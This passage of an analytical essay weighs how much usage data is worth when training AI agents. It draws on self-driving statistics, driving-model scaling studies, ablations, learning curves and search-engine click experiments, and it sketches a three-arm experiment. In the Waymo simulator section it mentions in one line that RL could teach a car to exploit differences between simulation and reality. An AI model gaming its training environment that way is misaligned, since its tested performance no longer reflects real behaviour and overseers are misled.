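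n = ln 20 / r = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo has driven nearly 275 million miles, but it wouldn't pass the test, which counts deaths regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

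Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles of driving by RAND's method. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for relying on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure how often they happen. RAND puts the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that its own rate is no higher by driving only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. A large improvement also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. Waymo (2026) found significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers have in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles there.

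The same calculation applies to the categories in which Tesla reports no crashes. A fleet passes the test if it has no crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had at least three. Tesla's airbag record passes if its estimate that human drivers would have had 4.1 such crashes is right. Its record of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists doesn't pass, because human drivers would be expected to hit only 0.52 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would hit none 59% of the time. At the human rate Waymo uses for serious crashes, drivers would have only about two in 10 million miles, so a fleet with none over that distance still wouldn't pass.

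Tesla's much larger supervised mileage can't fill this gap. Tesla's *Article 39*, a European regulatory filing, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. But those figures measure the software and an attentive driver together, and owners choose when to use FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman (2025) argues that the fine print doesn't support the company's broader claims of seven times fewer collisions.

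These calculations are about testing a car, but rarity also limits what a fleet can learn. Suppose a dangerous event happens once every 10 million miles. At 20 million miles a day, Tesla's customers would encounter it about 730 times a year. Waymo's cars, at 4 million miles a week, would encounter it about 21 times. This gives Tesla an advantage if its triggers catch the event and its labels are right. Whether 21 examples are enough depends on how much useful training data a simulator can generate from them.

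### How driving models improve with more data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) contains the best public measurements from inside one of these companies, Waymo. The researchers trained 84 models to predict the movements of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Each model received the positions of nearby road users over the previous five seconds, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicted the next 11 seconds. The largest model had about 130 times as many weights as the smallest.

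Waymo's data covered 5.6 million miles, a distance Tesla's customers drive with FSD in about seven hours. Waymo used only miles that its trained safety drivers drove by hand, which Baniodeh and colleagues describe as a quality-control measure. They also removed duplicates and uneventful stretches.

Baniodeh and colleagues found that prediction error fell steadily as they used more computing power, following a power law like those for language models. The best way to use ten times as much computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The improvement slowed at the largest scales. They think limited data and overlapping examples are more likely causes than the models approaching the limit of what anyone can predict about other drivers.

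Better prediction also led to better driving in simulation. Researchers adapted the models to plan a route and ran each through 30-second scenes with a mix of recorded and simulated road users. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing power grew. The progress criterion measures similarity to a human driver, which isn't the same as safety.

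The experiment doesn't show how much additional data alone would help, because model size, data and computing power all grew together. But the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so they had far more training examples per weight. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that most of the data is routine driving and that models need a lot of data to learn the rest. They suggest that choosing harder scenes might achieve the same results with less data. They also cite earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, who trained on 30,000 hours of driving and got significantly better results by increasing the share of rare scenes.

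In another experiment, they trained models only on the road users around the Waymo car, and the models still learned to predict how the Waymo car would move. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by the Waymo car. However, all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so they resemble the demonstrations more than footage from elsewhere would.

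### Using the same scenes as practice

Recorded scenes can also be starting points for trial and error. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares imitation with RL in a fast simulator, using increasing numbers of recorded scenes. Both improved with more scenes, but the RL model collided far less. It overtook the imitation model on progress towards the destination after about 1,000 scenes, and had almost stopped improving by 10,000. At least in that simulator, a model that could practise in the scenes needed only a modest number of them.

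Waymo researchers had found something similar in 2022, using about 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation worked well in ordinary situations, where the data had plenty of examples. Adding RL with simple safety rewards reduced failures by more than 38% in the hardest situations.

In 2025, Apple researchers trained a driving model entirely in simulation, without any human driving data. The model drove among copies of itself for 1.6 billion kilometres, and it beat the previous best models on three benchmarks, including tests that replayed real traffic.

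These experiments leave out much of what makes driving hard. Their simulators give the model exact positions, while a real car first has to work out from its sensors that the shape ahead is a mattress. The experiments also can't show how the car would behave on a real road. So they are good evidence that simulation can replace a lot of human driving data in training a car to decide what to do, but weak evidence about recognising unusual things.

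Newer simulators are meant to cover recognition as well. In February 2026 Waymo described one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The simulator produces camera images and lidar readings, and engineers can describe a scene in words or change the road layout. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant, which its cars are unlikely to meet often enough to learn from. But a simulated elephant may not behave like a real one, and RL could teach the car to exploit the difference. Waymo hasn't published how much the simulator reduces crashes.

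### What else separates Tesla and Waymo

Waymo had driverless cars before Tesla, despite having far fewer miles. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than five years before Tesla's first driverless rides. Tesla's customers have supervised about 37 times as many miles as Waymo has driven without a driver. According to Electrek, Musk once indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough and later raised the figure. Tesla's fleet has since passed 10 billion, and owners still have to watch the road.

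This counts against the idea that enough ordinary miles will solve driving automatically, but it is much weaker evidence that Waymo's data are better, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo's cars measure distances with lidar, while Tesla's have to estimate them from cameras, and Waymo's cars also use detailed maps. Waymo could concentrate on a few mostly sunny cities, while FSD has to work wherever a customer lives. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that a system using only cameras can't match Waymo's safety record. If he is right, Tesla's problem was its sensors, and better data wouldn't have solved it.

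Driverless mileage also reflects how much risk a company will accept. Teslarati reports that Tesla's total jumped after the company removed the safety monitors from most of its cars outside the Bay Area. The software may have been ready for some time, or Tesla may have become less cautious. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues that neither a few excellent rides nor a driving record with safety drivers aboard can settle this, and that only large driverless services produce the data needed to do so.

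Tesla's recent expansion from one city to six in a few months is some evidence for its approach, since expanding is easier if the software has already been trained on data from roads all over the country. But Waymo's crash rates also stayed low when it entered Atlanta and started serving airports, so skills learned from a small fleet's data can transfer to new places. The case supports simulation and careful data selection more clearly than sheer quantity of data. It doesn't show that Waymo wouldn't have used a large fleet if it had owned one.

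### From cars to software agents

Simulation should work better for software agents than for cars, because the online shop's tests give the same result in a container as on the programmer's computer, while a driving simulator has to imitate rain, tyres and impatient drivers. Agent developers have a similar problem only when a task depends on people or on systems they can't copy.

The log of someone driving a Tesla by hand is also a demonstration of what a competent person did at every moment. An agent's log mostly records the agent's own behaviour, much of it from older models, which brings the off-policy problems of reweighting old sessions. Waymo left this kind of data out of its scaling study. The closest equivalents to a driver's log are the employees' editing sessions that GitHub recorded and recordings of people working at computers.

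FSD miles are more like agent logs, since the software acts and a person supervises. But a driver who disagrees takes the wheel, often within seconds of the mistake. The takeover shows when the software went wrong and what the person did instead, while the programmer's complaint about refunds shows neither. Some drivers take over only out of impatience, but on average a takeover is probably more informative than a complaint. Tesla's experience is therefore a favourable case for usage data, and an agent company with the same number of users would probably learn less from each event.

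Software agents also differ from self-driving cars in perception. A large fleet is most obviously useful for photographing things that nobody thought to simulate. Agents need less of this kind of data because they read files exactly, without fog or glare. They can still misunderstand what a person wants, and vague requests may be the closest software equivalent of an unfamiliar object on the road.

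Driving data provides little evidence about long-horizon tasks. Waymo's models predicted 11 seconds ahead, and its simulated scenes lasted half a minute. An hour's drive takes thousands of decisions, but most of them have little effect on what happens ten minutes later, whereas an agent's early misreading of a request can affect the rest of the task. The steady gains in the scaling study therefore don't show how an agent's ability to carry out a long plan would improve with more logs.

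Self-driving cars also need to be more reliable than most AI agents. A car that crashed on 1% of its trips would be too dangerous to use, while an agent that completes 80% of its tasks can be worth paying for if someone checks the results. Most agent work therefore depends less on the rarest cases than driving does. The exception is an agent that can send payments or delete records unsupervised.

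RAND's calculation applies directly to such an agent. A developer needs about 300 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent ruins fewer than one task in 100, and it can run those in copied environments. It needs about 300,000 tasks, as varied as real work, to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. Few developers could build that many. A popular agent's users supply them quickly, but the logs often don't show whether the agent succeeded.

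## Measuring the marginal value of usage data

To measure the marginal value of usage data, a developer would train two copies of one base model with equal computing power, give only one of them the usage data, and test both on long tasks that neither has seen. If S(D, C) is the success rate after training on data D with computing power C, and U is the usage data, then

marginal value of U = S(D + U, C) − S(D, C).

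Keeping C fixed matters because a training run has room for a limited number of tokens, so usage data displaces other training. The copy without usage data should be trained further on its other data to fill that room. Otherwise the experiment also measures the value of extra training.

The result depends on D as well, so the same logs may be worth more to SpaceXAI than to Cursor.

To decide how to spend a budget, a developer needs to know the gain per dollar. Suppose that filtering logs and rebuilding sessions as tasks costs $200,000 and raises success from 50% to 53%, while $500,000 of expert-built tasks raises it to 56%. The expert tasks produce the larger gain, but the logs are the better purchase because they add 1.5 points per $100,000 and the expert tasks add 1.2. Both rates fall as spending grows, so the developer should shift money between the two until the last dollar spent on each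 adds the same amount.

### Swapping one ingredient

An ablation removes or replaces one ingredient and trains the model again. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports an ablation that used 1,000 pairs of office tasks made from the same source material. One task in each pair came with real files and the other with files that a model had written. The model trained on real files passed 43.3% of GDPval, a test of professional office work, and the one trained on synthetic files passed 41.4%. The worked solutions used 20.4 tool calls with real files and 8.0 with synthetic ones, so the real files gave more practice at inspecting messy material. But the 1.9-point difference in scores is small, equal to about four tasks if the test used each of the 220 public GDPval tasks once.

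*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) compares whole sources of coding tasks. Its developers collected 11,000 agent sessions from each of six public collections, using the same teacher model, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately on each set. Three of the collections gave these scores:

| Source of tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
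| SWE-smith | 59.4 | 39.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 |
| SWE-rebench | 68.8 | 42.0 | 29.2 | 23.1 |
| SWE-rebench-v2 | 62.4 | 36.8 | 33.7 | 24.0 |

SWE-rebench gives the best results on the two sets of bug fixes and the worst on terminal work. On NL2Repo, where the agent writes a whole repository from a description, the three sources differ by at most 1.4 points. So a source that is clearly better for fixing bugs may have almost no advantage on longer work. A developer who picks the test after seeing the results can make almost any source look good.

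None of these collections consists of customers' sessions. An ablation also measures an ingredient's value only at one amount, in one mixture and usually for a small model.

### Learning curves

A developer can measure how the value of data changes with quantity by training on increasing amounts and fitting a curve to the scores. One common choice is a logarithm, S(n) = s + k ln n, where S(n) is the score after training on n examples. Each doubling of n adds the same number of points, and one more example adds about k/n. Another common choice is a power law with a ceiling, S(n) = M − k n^(−c), where the gain from each doubling shrinks towards zero as the score approaches M.

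*Vela* (2026) reports one of the few curves showing how performance changes with the amount of data about users' behaviour. It fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on random subsets of its data. On its own benchmark, the score rose from 51.5 to 59.2 with 4,700 examples and to 63.0 with 75,000, so the first 4,700 examples added about twice as many points as the next 70,000. The average on general tests outside that domain also rose, from 55.8 with the smallest subset to 58.2 with the largest, so the data helped with more than users' habits.

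Predicting what more data would do is much harder. A logarithm through the scores for 4,700 and 75,000 examples adds 0.95 points per doubling. A power law with a ceiling of 64 passes through the same two scores and stays within 0.7 points of the logarithm between them, a gap that ordinary training noise could hide. With 1.2 million examples, however, the logarithm predicts 66.8 and the power law 63.8, so the two curves lead to opposite conclusions about whether collecting more data is worthwhile.

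Additional worked examples of coding tasks may stop improving a model fairly soon. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a model's success rate rose roughly logarithmically from 6.2% to 57.8% as the training set grew from zero to 60,000 samples, and that the gains began to level off beyond 48,000. The Copilot sample had 28 times that many long sessions in one week. If training a model to imitate logged sessions produced the same curve, a company with that many sessions would stop benefiting from more of them long before it had used them all. Real sessions are noisier and more varied than these samples, so their curve could flatten later or at a lower success rate.

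A curve for one data source also can't show whether another source would have worked as well. The offline test by Dong and colleagues at Tencent, where scores kept rising with more samples of users' final code, has this weakness. *FrogNano* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 300 tasks from public repositories, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.4% to 48.0%. Training on 300 synthetic tasks instead raised it to 49.1%. A test of only the repository tasks would have shown the 8.6-point gain, but not that synthetic tasks could produce as much.

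Four more rounds of 300 synthetic tasks, which the developers generated to suit the model's current ability, added 4.0, 3.6, 2.4 and 2.4 points. Returns diminished even though the supply of synthetic tasks is unlimited.

### Dividing the credit

Leave-one-out valuation compares a model trained on all sources with one trained on all but one, and attributes the difference in performance to the omitted source. It can mislead when sources overlap. Suppose a model scores 40% with neither usage data nor environments, 46% with usage data alone, 54% with environments alone and 56% with both. Leaving out usage data lowers the score by 2 points and leaving out environments lowers it by 10, so the two estimates account for only 12 of the 16 points gained from using both.

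Leave-one-out overstates the value of each data source when the sources depend on each other. *PhoneBuddy* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate phones, concludes that neither real apps nor mock apps are enough alone, because real apps provide realism while mock apps provide scale, resets and a way to check results. If each source alone raised the score by one or two points but both together raised it by 16, removing either one would lose most of the gain, so leave-one-out would credit each with nearly all of it.

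The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, avoids this problem. It averages a source's contribution over every order in which the developer could add the sources. In the example with overlap, usage data adds 6 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4. The Shapley value of environments is 12, and the two values add up to 16.

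The method needs a training run for every combination of sources, which means 4 runs for two sources and 1,024 for ten. It also measures each source's fair share of the credit, which isn't what a developer needs to know. A company that already has the environments gains 2 points from adding usage data, so it should base its spending on that gain.

### What A/B tests leave out

An A/B test on real users can detect small differences because it has many participants. To isolate the effect of usage data, a company would have to test two models that differ only in that data. Published trials usually compare a new model with an old one, and the two often differ in several other ways. Jackson and colleagues' trial of Composer comes closest to isolating the effect, but it doesn't show what the same computing power would have achieved with more simulated practice.

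A model can do well in tests with users and still have problems. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes 14 candidate models that GitHub tested in four rounds of online experiments. In the second round, GitHub learned that a model could match the old one on offline benchmarks and have a clean online scorecard without being ready to deploy. It then built a new benchmark as an initial quality filter.

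Long tasks make A/B tests harder, because each user completes few of them and people choose tasks partly based on what they think the agent can do. If the new model is better, users may give it harder tasks and reject its work just as often.

### What clicks are worth to a search engine

Economists have measured the marginal value of usage data much more directly for web search than for AI agents. Search engines record each query and the result the user clicked, and use these records to rank results for later users.

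*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%, without changing its algorithm or its index of web pages. Two research assistants and more than 500 online workers then used a seven-point scale to rate the top five results for 493 of the queries, with five of the 12 amounts of data. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

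For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising at 100% of the data. People made each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries accounted for 74% of searches. The experiment supports, for search, the same argument about rare cases that supporters of usage data make for agents.

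The method probably exaggerates how steeply quality was still rising with more data. To simulate having less data, Klein and colleagues multiplied each click count by a fraction and rounded down, so a result with a single recorded click lost it when the data was cut to 90%. If they had removed a tenth of the clicks at random, nine out of ten such results would have kept their click. They consider their estimates conservative, since Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller data and the proportional cuts left out sampling noise. These biases work in opposite directions, so their net effect is unclear.

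Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, reach a less dramatic conclusion about Bing, which is far larger than Cliqz. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and followed them for another year to see how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Since early and late searchers may differ, they used only the changes in clicks that came from Bing changing its top result. With n earlier searches for a query, their estimate of the click-through rate is

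r(n) = 0.1811 + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054.

Click-through rate rises almost logarithmically with the number of past searches for a query. Each doubling adds roughly half a percentage point, whether the query has had ten searches or a thousand. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's click data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If click-through rate measures quality, the exponent a in the flywheel model is below 0.05.

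They combined this estimate with a field experiment on 2,354 American desktop users. In one treatment, they paid people to try Bing and used a browser extension to reverse the order of its results. Bing's share of searches fell by 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so users may have cared only slightly about ranking quality. In their model, giving Google's data to Bing leaves Google's market share at 88.9%, while correcting users' beliefs about Bing and removing inertia lowers it to about 76%.

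Allcott and colleagues call the data analysis more speculative than the rest of their work because it rests on strong assumptions and covers only new queries. The experiment is consistent with a drop of up to 9 points from worse ranking, but even with a drop that large, sharing data has only a minor effect in their model.

The two studies are compatible because Cliqz was so small that its rare queries had almost no clicks, while Bing already had a lot of data. On a logarithmic curve, getting a rival's data can give a company that starts with very little many doublings of its data, but a large company only a few.

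*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment in China with a smaller search engine that built its search suggestions partly from the market leader's autocomplete service. The experiment randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users over 108 days to suggestions with or without this input. Without it, clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%. But the service provides the leader's finished suggestions, which combine its data with its algorithms, so losing it is more like losing access to a model for distillation than losing a set of logs.

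### From ranking pages to finishing tasks

These figures don't apply directly to agents. A search engine records how often people click each result for each query, and for some rare queries it has little other information to use. An agent can often work out how to handle rare cases from code and documentation.

Clicks are also better feedback than most of what users give an agent. A click arrives within seconds and identifies a particular result. The most popular queries in the Cliqz study received about 72 searches a week, so a search engine can record many people's responses to the same list of results and adjust it. Agent logs rarely contain feedback this quick and specific, or many users' responses to the same output.

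However, a small improvement in an agent's reliability matters more on longer tasks. Suppose that one mistake ruins a task, and that an agent finishes half of its 100-step tasks, which means it fails on about 0.69% of steps. If usage data lowered that rate to 0.63%, the agent would finish 53% of them. On ten-step tasks, the same improvement would raise success only from 93.3% to 93.8%. That gain would be hard to detect in a trial on short requests, so evidence from short sessions can underestimate the value of usage data for long tasks.

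### Three arms with equal computing power

A decisive experiment would start from one agent model and train it in three ways, with the same number of training steps in each:

- **Baseline:** more practice on the tasks and examples the developer already has.
- **Usage data:** the same training with part of that practice replaced by material from logs, including tasks rebuilt from users' sessions.
- **Synthetic tasks:** the same training with an equal part replaced by newly generated tasks.

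Comparing the usage arm with the baseline gives the marginal value of usage data. Comparing it with the synthetic arm shows whether the developer needed users to get that gain. A fourth arm with expert-built tasks would be easy to add. The developer should also record each arm's cost to calculate the gain per dollar.

The tasks in each arm of the experiment must be equally hard for the model at the start, or the experiment will partly measure differences in difficulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) is a good template. It compares sets of 512 tasks, and before training the model solves 49.8% of the tasks in one set and 48.3% in another. Each training run has 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each task. It repeats every run with the same three random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and tests the models on repositories absent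 from the training tasks. The sets differ in how carefully people screened the tasks, and none contains usage data.

In the usage arm, the agent's side of a log may come from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether gains come from users' feedback or from ordinary distillation. To avoid this, the developer could use only sessions with earlier versions of the same model, or have the model regenerate the agent's side.

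The choice of test could also decide the result. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 agent sessions in code editors made by their employer, JetBrains. In the third of sessions with at least three user messages, people switched between asking for explanations, plans, reviews, refactoring and fixes. A test made only from bug reports would therefore miss much of what the usage arm was trained on, while one made from the same customers' sessions would unfairly favour that arm. The developer should use both public long tasks and sessions from customers whose data it left out of training.

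*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports a convincing result for expert work. One training pass through 1,700 expert-built tasks raised a model's success rate on six outside benchmarks. Four came out after the developers had collected the data, and one has tasks lasting several hours, unlike anything in the training set.

*Trace2World* (2026) comes closest to testing the value of training on usage data. It rebuilt phone apps as training environments from recorded interactions, then trained a model on 2,048 single-app tasks. The model's success rate rose by 5.4 to 16.2 percentage points on four outside test suites, and from 26.0% to 50.7% on tasks that needed two apps. This is good evidence that recordings can be turned into useful environments. But the study compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so it doesn't show whether environments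 built without recordings would have worked as well. Recordings of app use also aren't necessarily records of customers using an agent. No published study appears to have compared training on a deployed agent's logs with training on synthetic tasks, at equal computing power and on long tasks.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

Suppose the baseline finishes 50% of the test tasks and usage data raises this to 53%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard formula for the number of independent attempts in each arm is

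n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47] / 0.03² ≈ 4,350.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A common correction for counting whole successes raises the answer to about 4,400 attempts per arm, or 13,200 for three arms. If each attempt used 10 million tokens at $1 per million, testing would cost $132,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

Finding enough long tasks is the harder part. METR's time-horizon suite had 228 tasks in January 2026. With one attempt per task in each arm, a developer could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more.

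Repeating each task 20 times gives more than 4,400 attempts, but they aren't independent, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Using the same tasks in every arm removes much of this problem, though usage data may still help a lot on some tasks and do harm on others. If the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest average gain that 228 tasks can reliably detect is about 3.7 points, however often the developer repeats them. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 350 different tasks, each repeated many times.

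Training itself adds noise, since the same recipe with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the developer needs at least four training runs per arm to detect a 3-point gain, even with unlimited test tasks. At the scale of a frontier model, these extra runs would cost far more than the testing. A developer would probably run the experiment on a smaller model first and accept some doubt about whether the result holds for a larger one.

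### What each kind of evidence isolates

| Evidence | Outcome measured | Task length | Comparison | Does it isolate usage data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of rare cases and feedback loops | Share of unseen requests, market share | Any, by assumption | Less data in the same model | Yes, but only under the assumptions |
| Studies of agent logs | Session length, commits, complaints | Mostly minutes | None | No |
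| Training on chatbot logs | Judges' preferences, instruction following | A few messages | Often the same or similar requests without users' reactions | Yes, for reactions in short chats |
| Cursor's trial of Composer | Edits kept, complaints, speed | Mostly under an hour | Presumably an earlier version | Partly, with no equal-compute alternative |
| Tencent's Echo | Acceptance rate | A few lines of code | Earlier model, without a control group in the monthly figures | No |
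| Google's customised agent | Iterations, code accepted and kept | Everyday engineering | Ordinary Gemini model | No, because logs were one of many sources |
| Published training recipes | Benchmark scores | Minutes to hours | Base model or rivals | No |
| Spending on training data | Prices and sales | Varies | None | No |
| Comparisons between companies | General benchmark scores | Mixed | Other companies | No |
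| Grok with Cursor's data | Office and coding benchmarks | Up to several hours | Earlier Grok models and rivals | No |
| Self-driving cars | Crashes, prediction error | Seconds to a single trip | Human drivers, smaller models | No |
| Click data at Cliqz | Ratings of search results | One query | Same algorithm with less data | Yes, for ranking |
| Click data at Bing | Clicks on the top result | One query | Same query with fewer past searches | Yes, under strong assumptions |
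| Matched training sets for agents | Success on held-out tasks | Minutes to hours | Similar-sized sets from other sources | No, because no set comes from a deployed agent's logs |
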